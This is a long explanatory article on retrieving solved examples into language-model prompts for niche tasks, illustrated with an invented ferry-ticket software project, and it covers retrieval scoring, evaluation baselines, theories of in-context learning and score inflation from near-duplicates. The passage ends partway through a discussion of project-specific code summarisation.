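# Retrieved examples and language models on niche and community-specific tasks: what they add, what they cost and how they are tested

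## How retrieved examples are put into a prompt

Example retrieval adapts a large language model to a task without changing the model. A search program selects the solved cases most similar to the new case from a store and places them before it in the prompt. The technique suits tasks that a small group does in its own way. A software project may have its own format for change notes, and a forum's moderators may share a sense of what can stay up that no newcomer would guess. The group's past work usually reveals these conventions, whereas the new case alone seldom does and broad training text contains little about them.

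### Models, tokens and weights

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it does one thing over and over: from the tokens so far, it estimates how likely each possible next token is. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these estimates:

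$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

To write an answer, the program chooses a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs again.

The estimates depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the first phase of training as learning to predict the next word across a large body of unlabelled text. A general model has had this broad training, usually with some further training in following instructions, but has not been adapted to the task at hand.

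A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model, including instructions, background, examples and the question. All of it has to fit into the context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to a working memory, separate from the text the model was trained on. Context windows have grown large, and several of Anthropic's models accept a million tokens. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

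A user who wants different output can change the prompt, which affects one request, or change the model's weights, which affects every later request. Changing the weights requires access to them and is done by fine-tuning, which is further training on data from the task. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a black-box model does not expose its weights. Users send text to the owner's service and get text back.

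Some model owners will run the training for a customer, but OpenAI, one of the largest, has restricted this service. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google still offers fine-tuning for some Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer prepares a dataset and submits a job. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* says that the tuned model goes to an endpoint, an address for requests, in the customer's own project. Where no such service exists, a user can change only the prompt.

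### From the store to the prompt

Pierhead, an invented software project for selling ferry tickets, illustrates the procedure. Each time its developers change the code, they add a one-line description in a house style. The line consists of the area of the program, a colon, the fault as a user would have experienced it, a semicolon, and one of three words for the people who prepare releases. "Safe" means the change can go out at once, "watch" means it needs a trial on one ferry line first, and "hold" means it must wait for the next major version. The developers mark any change that involves money "watch". This rule is a convention, a regular way of doing a task that a group shares and that the input alone, here the code change, does not reveal.

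Five entries from Pierhead's invented records, with the code changes put into words:

| Past change (input) | Accepted description (output) |
|---|---|
| Charge return tickets once, not twice | fares: return tickets cost double; watch |
| Keep the pence when paying money back to a card | refunds: cards got back too little; watch |
| Round the corners of the legend box | map: legend box looked out of place; safe |
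| Correct the port number on the install page | docs: install page gave the wrong port; safe |
| Let sessions run for an hour | login: sessions ended after a minute; hold |

For today's change, "Round child prices to the nearest penny instead of down", Pierhead's maintainers would accept "fares: child tickets came out a penny short; watch".

The first step is to build a store of past inputs, each paired with the output that the group accepted. A larger store helps, presumably because it is more likely to hold a close match to the new input. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) increased their store of question-and-answer pairs from 1,000 to 70,000. Accuracy rose with the size of the store when they retrieved the examples, but hardly changed when they drew them at random.

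Next, the retriever scores every stored input against the new input. It compares only inputs because the new output does not exist yet. For Pierhead, it compares the new code change with stored code changes and retrieves the highest-scoring ones along with their accepted descriptions.

The retriever then keeps the *k* entries with the highest scores. The right number depends on the task and the space available. GPT-3, the OpenAI model in those experiments, had a context window of only 2,048 tokens, and Liu and colleagues used two examples for describing tables, three for judging film reviews and up to 64 for short factual questions. Entries selected only by their individual scores may be near-copies of each other. Luo and colleagues describe two ways to address this. One is to sort the store into *k* clusters and take the best match from each, and the other is to choose the examples in sequence,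 with each choice depending on those already made.

Liu and colleagues put the closest example first by default, and changing the order had small effects in their tests. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, reversing the order raised the score from 41.6 to 42.8 per cent, and three random orders scored in between. On two other question sets, the default did slightly better. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the order moved a model from near-chance to the best results then known, but they also report that models are less sensitive to order when the examples are retrieved.

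What remains is assembly. The program writes an instruction ("Describe this code change in one line"), then the examples, each input followed by its output, then the new input with the place for its output left empty. The answering model receives the whole string and continues it. Formally, if *C* is the string of examples, *x* the new input and *y* the output, the model generates from

$$p(y\mid C,x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid C,x,y_{<t})$$

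Adding retrieved examples to a prompt changes only the text the model conditions on, not its weights. Researchers disagree about why this affects the output so much. Each example also makes the prompt longer and therefore more expensive, because prompts are billed by the token.

### Two ways to score similarity

The older kind of retriever counts shared words. Its standard formula is BM25, which search engineers developed for ranking documents. For a new input *x* and a stored input *d*, one common form is

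$$\text{score}(x,d)=\sum_{t\in x}\log\frac{N}{n_t}\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the new input. *N* is the number of entries in the store and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number that contain the word, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. If Pierhead's store held 10,000 changes, with "round" in 20 of them and "the" in 9,000, "round" would weigh about 6.2 and "the" about 0.1. The fraction accounts for repetition, where *f<sub>t,d</sub>* is how often the word occurs in the stored input, |*d*| is that input's length and *L* is the average length in the store.

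The two parameters control how much repeated words and entry length affect the score. *Okapi BM25*, a page from a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, explains both by their extreme values. When *k*<sub>1</sub> is 0, the formula considers only whether a word is present, and when *k*<sub>1</sub> is very large, it behaves like a raw count. Between these extremes, each repeat adds less than the one before. At *k*<sub>1</sub> = 1.5, in an entry of average length, one occurrence makes the fraction 0.40, two make it 0.57 and ten make it 0.87; it never reaches 1. The parameter *b* ranges from 0, where length makes no difference, to 1, where the formula fully corrects for length so that a long entry does not rank higher merely because it contains more words. Common settings are between 1.2 and 2 for *k*<sub>1</sub> and between 0.5 and 0.8 for *b*.

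On the Pierhead change, BM25 makes a typical error by matching the new input to the entry about the corners of the legend box. Both contain "round", which has the highest weight of any word the input shares with the five entries. The refund entry is about the same kind of fault as the new input, but the two share only "the" and "to".

Dense retrieval is meant to catch such cases. A second, usually much smaller model, the encoder, turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The retriever then compares two embeddings *u* and *v*, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

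$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Identical directions give 1, and perpendicular ones give 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. The encoder can be unrelated to the model that answers, so the method works even when that model is a black box. Liu and colleagues had no access to GPT-3's weights or embeddings, so they used RoBERTa, which is freely available.

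Neither dense retrieval nor word matching is always better. Tang and colleagues report that dense retrieval dominates current systems, but call word matching the safer choice for identifiers, proper names and snippets of code, all of which are common in a project like Pierhead. They also cite a study in which an off-the-shelf BM25 retriever beat three popular dense ones. Many systems run both and merge the two rankings, which requires keeping two indexes.

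### Examples and passages

The same machinery can also retrieve passages, which state facts or rules, whereas a retrieved example is a past input together with its accepted output. If Pierhead had a contributors' guide with the sentence "Use 'watch' for any change to what a passenger pays or gets back", that sentence would be a passage, and the refund entry in the table would be an example of the same convention. An example can also supply a fact, as a passage does. One test question in Liu and colleagues' study asked which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, were modelled on. The retriever found a stored question about the same gardens whose answer mentioned the Persian style, so the pair was an example in form but also contained the relevant fact.

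Passage retrieval and example retrieval have separate origins, a year apart. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave passage retrieval the name that made it famous. Lewis, Perez and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, had a dense retriever find the best few for each question, and joined each chunk to the question as input for BART, a text generator with 400 million weights. They trained the generator and the question encoder together but left the chunk encoder unchanged. Liu and colleagues retrieved examples for GPT-3 without training the answering model. They trace the idea of working from similar past cases to machine translation in 1991, but the later neural systems of this type that they review all needed a generator trained for the purpose, while GPT-3 needed only the cases in its prompt. Tang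 and colleagues describe the prompt as the default place for retrieved passages too, although in some newer systems the model itself decides when and what to search.

### The ladder of comparisons

A good score with retrieved examples does not yet show that retrieval earned it. To find out, researchers run the same inputs under several conditions, each with more help than the last. For Pierhead, with two examples per prompt, the results might look like this (the outputs are invented, like the rest of the case):

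| Condition | Examples in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | none, only the instruction and the change | Fix rounding error in child fare calculation |
| Random examples | the install page and the legend box | fares: child tickets were a penny short; safe |
| Retrieved examples | return tickets and card refunds | fares: child tickets came out a penny short; watch |
| Oracle retrieval | two precedents that a maintainer picked by hand | fares: child tickets came out a penny short; watch |

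The difference between results with no examples and with random ones measures what any sample of the group's work conveys: the format, the usual length and the set of permitted endings. This difference is smaller if the instruction already spells these out. The difference between random and retrieved examples measures what similarity adds. In this case, it adds the word "watch", which the model could hardly get from a note about an install page. The comparison is fair only if the random examples come from the same store and are equal in number to the retrieved ones. It also needs more than one random draw, because accuracy can vary widely between draws. When Liu and colleagues drew five random sets for judging the tone of sentences from film reviews, GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 86.9 to 95.8 per cent.

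Their main results cover this middle step, with equal numbers of examples on both sides of the comparison and the random draw repeated five times. They also added a check that deserves wider use, which leaves out the language model and copies the answer of the nearest stored case or the majority answer among the nearest few.

| Task (measure) | Random examples | Retrieved, general encoder | Retrieved, encoder trained to compare sentences | Copying the nearest answers |
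|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy, %) | 88.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| Describing tables (BLEU, overlap with a reference text) | 28.4 | 40.3 | 38.1 | 14.1 |
| Natural Questions (exact match, %) | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| Web Questions (exact match, %) | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 23.9 |
| TriviaQA (exact match, %) | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 26.2 |

Similar examples did better than random ones in nine of the ten comparisons, and by a wide margin on the tables, the task most like Pierhead's. The exception was TriviaQA, where examples chosen with the general encoder did worse than random ones. Training the encoder on sentence comparison improved results on questions but lowered them on reviews and tables.

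Copying did far worse than prompting throughout the table, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the retriever and GPT-3 each contribute. That seems right for these rows. But when they used an encoder trained on film-review sentiment itself, copying reached 92.5 per cent against 93.4 for the full method, so GPT-3 added very little to a retriever that was already good at the task.

The top step, from retrieved text to oracle retrieval, measures how much search errors lower the score. In an oracle condition the experimenter supplies the right text directly. If Pierhead's retriever had matched words and returned the legend box, the output might have slipped back to "safe", while the oracle condition would still have given "watch", and the difference would have been due to the retriever. Without this condition the final score is hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues note that it combines cases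 where the retriever never found the evidence with cases where the model received the evidence and ignored it. The score can also overstate how well the retriever worked. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly in 11.8 per cent of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

On MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions with written answers, BART without retrieval scored 41.6 on BLEU and their system with its own search scored 44.2. The best system of the time, which received the passages supplied with the dataset, scored 49.9. Search errors account for only part of the gap between the two systems. The top system was a different model, and some of the questions, such as one about the weather in Volcano, California, had no answer in Wikipedia, which their system searched.

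The oracle is harder to define for examples than for passages. A passage can be checked for the fact it should contain, but no dataset marks one past case as the right precedent for a new one. A possible stand-in is a score that Luo and colleagues describe for training retrievers, which measures how probable the model finds the known correct answer when a candidate example is in the prompt. This oracle depends on the model that does the scoring. Human choices can also vary, since two Pierhead maintainers could easily pick different precedents for the child fares.

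## Whether examples teach a new task or call up a known one

In the Pierhead case, two precedents about money changed the last word of the output from "safe" to "watch" without changing any of the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and explain it in three ways. The model may use the examples to recognize which of its training tasks it now faces. It may learn a new rule from them. Or it may copy, with small adjustments, from the example most like the new input. A single model can do all three, but the explanations lead to different advice about which examples to retrieve, and they differ on whether examples can convey a convention that no training text contained.

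### Recognising a known task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and colleagues, 2021) derives in-context learning from the fact that training text is coherent over long stretches. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it has inferred what kind of document the text comes from, so training favours that inference. Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a concept. Their example prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". Few ordinary documents read like this, but every line fits the concept of a biography, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

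If the possible tasks form a list, as in the version that *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) sets out, the prediction is

$$p(y\mid C,x)=\sum_{\tau}p(y\mid C,x,\tau)\,p(\tau\mid C,x)$$

As before, *C* is the string of examples, *x* the new input and *y* the output, and *τ* runs over the tasks. The model takes a weighted average of the predictions that the different tasks would give. By Bayes' rule, each task's weight is proportional to how common the task was in training, multiplied by how probable the prompt would be if that were the task. Xie and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum because their concepts can vary continuously. They assume only that good next-word prediction is equivalent to using the formula, not that the model works through it explicitly.

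Suppose a model knows two house styles for Pierhead's release word. In the size style, small changes are "safe" and larger ones are "watch" or "hold". In the money style, any change that involves money is "watch". The size style was nine times as common in training, so its weight starts at 0.9 and the money style's at 0.1. For a small change that involves money, such as today's rounding of child fares, the money style gives "watch" a probability of 0.9 and the size style gives it 0.1.

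With no examples, the probability of "watch" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. The card-refund entry was also a small change involving money, and its developers marked it "watch", so adding it multiplies the weight of the money style by 0.9 and that of the size style by 0.1. The two weights are then equal. Adding the return-ticket entry multiplies them by the same factors again.

| Examples in the prompt | Weight of money style | Weight of size style | Probability of "watch" |
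|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Card refunds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Card refunds, return tickets | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Legend box, install page | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The last row assumes that both styles are equally likely to mark a small change unrelated to money as "safe", so those entries give no evidence of which style is in use. The formula has no term for similarity, so the similar examples help only because the two styles disagree about them. Any other entry on which the styles disagreed would help too, even if it had little to do with child fares.

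Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one. The proof requires the right concept's predictions to differ from each wrong concept's by more than the error caused by the unnatural joins between examples. When the difference is smaller, longer examples still reduce prediction error, because the inputs carry information as well as the outputs. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic text, which learned from examples only when the text had the hidden-concept structure.

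The proof assumes that the right concept is among those in the model's training data, which is the point in dispute for a niche convention. No outsider has seen Pierhead's release notes, but the training data probably includes many procedures that ask for extra care with money, and Pierhead's rule could count as a variant of those. The theory does not establish how broad a concept is in real training text. Recognition can also fail for tasks that look familiar. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports tests of whether a single example, such as "Germany" labelled "Berlin", calls up the word "capital" inside the model. Models recognised the task on some datasets but not on others.

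*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a more recent theoretical paper, splits the error into the gap between the trained model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty about the task that even the ideal predictor would have. The second part does not depend on the model, so a stronger model cannot make up for examples that leave the task ambiguous.

### Random labels

If examples only identify the task, it should matter little whether their answers are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) on six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used each model in two ways, predicting the label from the input or scoring the input given each possible label, which they counted as 12 models. The 26 datasets were all classification or multiple-choice tasks, such as judging sentiment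 or deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Each prompt contained 16 randomly drawn examples, and they repeated the draw five times. For the two largest models, they used only six of the datasets and three draws.

They then replaced the correct labels in the examples with random labels from the permitted set. Nearly all the models lost 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They also tested examples in which every label was wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these examples still provided 92 to 100 per cent of the usual benefit. The exception was GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, whose classification performance fell by nearly 10 per cent.

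Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show what the inputs look like, which labels exist and the format in which the two are presented. A baseline that uses randomly chosen examples also provides all of this information.

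However, a general model largely knows their tasks. It needs no example to connect "terrible" with "negative". If someone shuffled "safe", "watch" and "hold" among Pierhead's entries, the prompt would no longer contain the money rule, and the model could only guess the rule from the words' ordinary meanings. The result also does not carry over to longer outputs. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* reports that wrong outputs in the examples significantly reduce performance when the task is to write text, as it is at Pierhead.

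### Learning a new mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, set out to measure recognition and learning separately. They define task recognition as whatever a model can do without knowing which example input belongs to which example label:

$$p\big(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)$$

In task learning, the model uses the pairing of inputs and labels in the examples to learn which label goes with which input. Pan and colleagues isolated task recognition by using random labels, as Min and colleagues had. They isolated task learning by removing all task wording from the prompt and replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 and "negative" 0. They drew a new assignment for every prompt, so the pairs were the only source of information about what the labels meant. A third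 condition, with natural wording and correct labels, let the model use both abilities.

The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights and up to 32 examples. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as examples were added. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with eight examples, beat guessing by about 10 points. With arbitrary labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, whereas large ones improved steadily. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved but did not catch up. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on easier ones, such as judging sentiment.

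These findings largely reconcile the two sides. Pan and colleagues point out that most of the earlier random-label experiments used models of at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples, a range in which models learn only weakly from the pairs. The largest models now in use are far more capable, so the pairing presumably matters more for them than Min and colleagues' averages suggest.

It is less clear whether the mapping is really new. A model that learns to write 1 for a favourable review still relies on the distinction it already had between favourable and unfavourable, and only the label is new. Pan and colleagues concede that such learning could be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". They also mention theories in which processing the examples acts like a few steps of training on a smaller model inside the large one. Pierhead's rule resembles their arbitrary labels because "involves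 money" is a familiar distinction and only its link to "watch" is local. The arbitrary-label experiments don't include the harder test of a convention based on a distinction the model has never encountered.

Studies of models' internal workings support treating the two abilities as separate. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, identified different heads for each ability. The recognition heads move the model's internal state towards a region associated with the task, and the learning heads rotate it within that region towards the correct label. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning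 tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. A model that recognises familiar tasks well may therefore still be poor at learning unfamiliar ones.

### Copying from the nearest example

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a simpler mechanism that needs two attention heads in different layers of the model. The earlier head records, at each token, which token came just before it. The later one, the induction head, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes it more probable as the next output. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, B becomes more probable. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

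The model could produce the Pierhead results by this kind of copying, without knowing the money rule. The release word always follows a semicolon. In the prompt with the two entries about money, that word is "watch" both times, and in the prompt with the legend box and the install page, it is "safe" both times. A correct last word is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred the convention.

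Olsson and colleagues argue that larger models also have a looser version, in which the earlier text need only resemble the current text. They compare this to finding a nearest neighbour. This explains why copying should be strongest when the retrieved input nearly matches the new one. Random examples match the new input in little except layout, so the model gives them all similar attention, and their outputs favour different answers. A near-identical input matches along its whole length, so attention can concentrate on that example, whose accepted output comes next in the text.

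The evidence that induction heads support in-context learning is strong for small models and weaker for large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and switched off heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which the models' use of context improved sharply, and switching them off in small models removed much of that improvement. The researchers describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Predicting repeated phrases directly improves this score, so it is only loosely related to performance on a task with examples.

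Later tests show a similar pattern. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-weight model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a narrower test that removed only the strongest induction head. This had a significant effect on copying in three small models and a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the non-attention component of the same layer had an equal or larger effect.

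Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models of a billion weights on the same text. For one, they ignored errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 per cent of all tokens, so that training did little to reward copying. That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. Yet on 34 tasks that call for producing an answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing those of Greece and China, it averaged 19.5 per cent against the ordinary model's 20.6. Learning from examples evidently does not depend on a strong ability to copy, at least in models of this size.

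Şahin and colleagues then removed from the prompts any example whose answer was also the correct answer to the test question. The ordinary model's score fell from 20.6 to 15.1 per cent, and on three tasks that involved whole sentences it fell from 39.2 to 4.7. The score of the model with suppressed copying rose to 22.1. So part of the ordinary model's score had come from repeating answers in the prompt. The drop probably overstates copying somewhat, because in a task with few possible answers, removing these examples leaves only labels that are wrong for the test question.

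### How near-duplicates inflate scores

Copying distorts an evaluation when the store and the test set contain nearly the same cases. Suppose Pierhead's developers correct the child fares in the main program, then make the same correction in the version for older phones and reuse the description. If an experimenter divides past changes between the store and the test set at random, one copy may land in each. The retriever then finds the matching change in the store, and the model repeats its description and is scored as correct without needing to understand the convention.

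Most of an apparent gain from retrieval can come from a modest share of test inputs that have a twin in the store. Suppose a fifth of the inputs have one, and with retrieved examples the model gets 95 per cent of those right and 50 per cent of the others. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50, or 59 per cent. If random examples give 45 per cent on both kinds of input, retrieval appears to add 14 points overall, but it adds only 5 on inputs without a twin.

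A score of 59 is a fair forecast of the tool's usefulness if a fifth of Pierhead's future changes also repeat earlier ones, though it is still poor evidence that the model has learned anything. The forecast is wrong when the test contains repeats that would not occur in real use.

Splitting the data by date deals with many of these problems. The experimenter puts everything before a cut-off into the store and tests on what came later, so the retriever cannot return a case from the future. It can still return a fix that was made before the cut-off and repeated after it, but a real user would have had that precedent too. Leaving a gap of a few weeks between the store and the test set reduces the effect of bursts of related work.

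Removing duplicates is a stricter safeguard. The experimenter compares each test input with the store, by shared word sequences or by embeddings, and deletes stored entries above a chosen similarity threshold. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, because lightly edited copies survive if it is too high, and useful precedents that retrieval is meant to find are deleted if it is too low. Reporting accuracy separately for inputs with close, middling and distant precedents avoids the need to choose a single threshold. The copying baseline that Liu and colleagues used is a further check.

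Neither safeguard covers the model's training data, which may include the test cases if Pierhead's records were public. That would raise the scores with random examples too, so it would distort the overall scores more than the difference between retrieved and random examples.

### Predictions for conventions and for similarity

Taken on its own, each explanation leads to different expectations for a project like Pierhead.

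| Situation | If examples identify a known task | If examples teach a mapping | If the model copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convention resembles nothing in training | Examples convey the format but not the rule | A large model with enough correct pairs can pick it up | Correct outputs only where a close precedent exists |
| Some stored outputs are wrong | Little harm | Harm that grows with the share of errors | Serious harm when the nearest output is wrong |
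| Similar examples replace random ones | A gain only if they separate rival tasks | A gain if the rule differs between kinds of case | A gain that grows with the closeness of the match |
| The new input has no close precedent | No special difficulty | No special difficulty once the model has the rule | Failure, or a misleading copy |

Retrieving similar examples does not help on every task. A survey by Luo and colleagues cites several studies in which random examples did better than retrieved ones on commonsense reasoning, where the questions concern everyday situations. Another study in the survey found that retrieved examples also harmed coreference resolution, which means working out whom or what a pronoun refers to. A plausible explanation is that a general model already knows how to answer everyday questions, so a similar example adds little about the task, but the model sometimes copies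 the example's answer. That answer may be wrong for the new question, since two questions about the same objects can have different answers.

Results differ greatly for semantic parsing, the translation of a sentence into a formal query. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which examples chosen by BM25 did more than 25 per cent better than random ones, and a retriever trained for the task did 30 per cent better. The designers of a query language decide its format, and broad training text may contain little of it, so semantic parsing is much closer to a niche convention than commonsense reasoning is. Choosing examples by similarity alone may still work poorly, since another study in the survey found that variety among the examples matters when the model is unfamiliar with the symbols it has to produce.

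Luo and colleagues consider it unknown why similar examples help. They note that retrieval helps text generation more than it helps classification, which is consistent with models copying from the examples, but that copying does not explain why classification improves at all.

### Retrieved examples as noisy evidence

A separate line of theory leaves the mechanism aside and asks how large the error can be when the examples are similar to the new case but imperfect. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, study a simple setting in which the task is to predict a number from *d* features by a linear rule *β*. The prompt contains *m* ordinary examples, whose outputs have noise of variance *σ*², and *n* retrieved ones. The retrieved inputs lie close to the new input, and their outputs have noise of variance *σ*<sub>r</sub>². If that noise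 is the same for all retrieved examples, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

$$\sigma^2+\frac{dm}{(m+n)^2}\sigma^2+\frac{d^2n}{(m+n)^2}\sigma_{\mathrm r}^2+\lVert\beta\rVert^2\left[\frac{d}{m}+d^2\left(\frac{n}{m+n}\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is noise in the new case itself, which no method can remove. The next two come from noise in the examples and eventually shrink as *n* grows. The expression in brackets is systematic error, and its last part increases with *n*. With ten ordinary examples, the squared fraction is 0.03 for two retrieved examples, 0.25 for ten and 0.81 for ninety. Past a certain point, therefore, more retrieved examples stop helping and the error levels off. If the noise also increases with distance from the new input, each further example is less reliable than the last, and the error can grow without limit.

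Guo and colleagues tested ATLAS and RAVEN, two models built to work with retrieved text, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Accuracy rose with the first retrieved examples and then fell. They put the useful range at up to about 20 examples on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA. Retrieved passages raised accuracy more slowly but continued to raise it as more were added, which they attribute to the much larger collection the passages are drawn from.

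The ceiling in the formula comes partly from the simplified model. Its single attention layer is tuned to inputs spread over the whole range and cannot adjust when all the retrieved inputs cluster around the new one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the retrieved outputs would avoid the problem, but the model could then no longer adapt to other kinds of prompt.

Their theory also assumes that the retrieved outputs follow the right rule apart from noise. So do the earlier bounds of Li et al., in *Fine-Grained Analysis of In-Context Linear Estimation*, which show that examples more closely aligned with the new input reduce the error. For conventions that assumption is doubtful, because a store may mix the habits of several groups. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, drop it. They consider tasks with two possible labels and represent the model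 as a majority vote among the *n* retrieved examples. For a large enough store, the error beyond the unavoidable minimum is at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{K\lambda^2}{\kappa^{b+1}}\,n^{-(b+1)/2}$$

Here *ε* is an upper limit on the share of new cases where the store's labels are an unreliable guide to the group's labels. On the remaining cases, *κ* measures how clearly the store's labels favour the right one. The number *λ* measures how much the store's inputs differ in distribution from the group's, *b* is larger when fewer cases are borderline, and *K* is a constant.

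Most random examples from the right group lie far from the new case and contribute little to the vote, so their error bound falls more slowly than the bound for retrieved examples. In one typical setting, it falls as *n*<sup>−1/3</sup> rather than *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, which with 64 examples gives 1/4 rather than 1/8, before constants. But adding examples to the prompt does not reduce *ε*, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the store can guarantee an error below *ε*/2. The proof does not cover a written rule from the group itself, because the rule is information from another source.

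A plain vote is only a rough substitute for a language model, which already has some knowledge of, for example, what a favourable review looks like. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested a current language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on sentences that many people had rated for sentiment, with about 40 per cent disagreement. The task was to predict how one person would rate a sentence, which treats each person as a one-member community with its own rating convention. The store drew on 59,235 ratings by 1,481 people, or about 40 each.

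Examples retrieved from the person's own ratings did much better than a random selection of them. When Zhu and colleagues added the ratings of 100 other people to the store, retrieval kept its lead for prompts of up to 16 examples. As other people's ratings made up more of the store, accuracy fell steadily, until random examples from the right person did better than the most similar examples from everyone. Using the larger Qwen3.5-27B did not remove the bias. Pierhead would run the same risk if it enlarged its store with records from another ticketing project that marks small fare changes "safe".

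## The case that examples supply a group's conventions

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a person's past ratings were the best guide to their next one. The case for retrieving examples on niche tasks is a generalisation from situations like this. If a niche task is hard because of the group's conventions, a model benefits a lot from seeing past cases with their accepted outputs, while reading the input more intelligently helps little.

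Past cases should also reveal more than a description does, because accepted outputs contain habits that the description's writer didn't notice or think worth mentioning. Pierhead's contributors' guide may explain when to use "watch", but it could easily leave out that every entry in the project's records puts the fault in the past tense. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) cites studies in which models summarised code without any examples, and the summaries often lacked detail and missed the project's own terms.

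If examples supply a group's conventions, examples from the group should help a model more than the same number from elsewhere, and examples of a practice should help more than a description of it. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on software.

### Ten examples from the same project

Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization*, made an early comparison of examples from the same project with examples from other projects. The task was to write a short comment telling developers what a function (a named block of code) does. Ahmed and Devanbu expected projects to differ in names, technical terms and documentation style, and noted that a young project rarely has the thousands of examples needed for training. They used Codex, an OpenAI code model with a 4,000-token prompt limit.

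The baseline prompt contained ten functions with their comments, drawn at random from a dataset covering many other projects in the same programming language. The other prompt instead used ten functions from the project itself. Ahmed and Devanbu checked each function's creation date and used only examples older than the function under test. They don't describe searching for similar functions, so the comparison measures the benefit of taking examples from the same project, regardless of what those functions do.

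Over eight projects, the average score rose from 21.74 to 24.37 on BLEU-4. This measure compares the output with a reference text, here the developers' own comment:

$$\text{BLEU-4}=100\cdot\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

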